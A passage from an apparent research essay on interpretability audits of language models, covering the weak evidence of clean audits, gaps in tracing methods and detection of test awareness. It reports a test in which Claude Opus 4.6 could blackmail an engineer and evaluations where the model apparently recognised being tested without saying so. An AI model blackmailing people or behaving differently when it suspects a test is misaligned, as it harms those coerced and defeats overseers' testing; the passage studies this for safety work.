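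This suggests that a traced path is more useful for finding the training data that caused a fault than for editing the model where the path runs. Correcting that data doesn't depend on a particular neuron or layer, so it avoids the problem that Hase and colleagues found, and the correction can carry over to the next model.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an audit finds no hidden motive or dangerous association. It is tempting to conclude that there is none, but how much we should learn from a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. If p is the probability of a problem before the audit, and s is the chance that the audit finds it if it exists, then, ignoring false alarms,

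probability of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Say p is 10 per cent. If s is 12 per cent, as in the audit of the chocolate model, a clean result lowers the probability only to 8.9 per cent. Ten independent clean results would lower it to 3 per cent. But if all ten attempts read the wrong layer, they aren't independent, and the last nine add little evidence.

With a real model, we don't know s. Researchers can estimate it by planting problems and looking for them, but problems nobody has thought of may be harder to find. Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that we shouldn't rely on interpretability to show that a model is safe, because the tools make errors and we have no good way of telling how much they have missed. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had a similar worry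 about Cammarata's work on neurons. He thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if we can make sense of some of what a neuron does.

Tracing methods can miss things in several ways. Self-repair can hide a component's role from ablation. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions can also miss something the model has written in its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. The researchers checked the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each answer and found this suspicion less often there than in the answers themselves. The answers were thousands of tokens long, and the relevant passage was a small part of each.

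The usual reply is that incomplete evidence can still be useful, because developers can combine it with other checks. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI takes this view of safety testing in general, and considers a combination of fixed tests, monitoring in use and adversarial audits more convincing than any one of them.

I think this reply is right, but the benefit is smaller than it seems. Suppose ordinary testing misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and an internal audit misses 88 per cent. If their failures are independent, the two together still miss 26 per cent. The audit would be much more useful if it mainly caught the models that ordinary testing misses.

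There is some reason to expect this when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of answers, and on seven of those, the model never mentioned it. The descriptions also suggested this awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations (4 per cent), both about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from this awareness.

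Such readings may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but it now prioritises monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't mention and finding the causes of faults that have already appeared. Neither task requires a full understanding of the model. For example, a reading that suggests a model has recognised a test gives its developers a reason to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.
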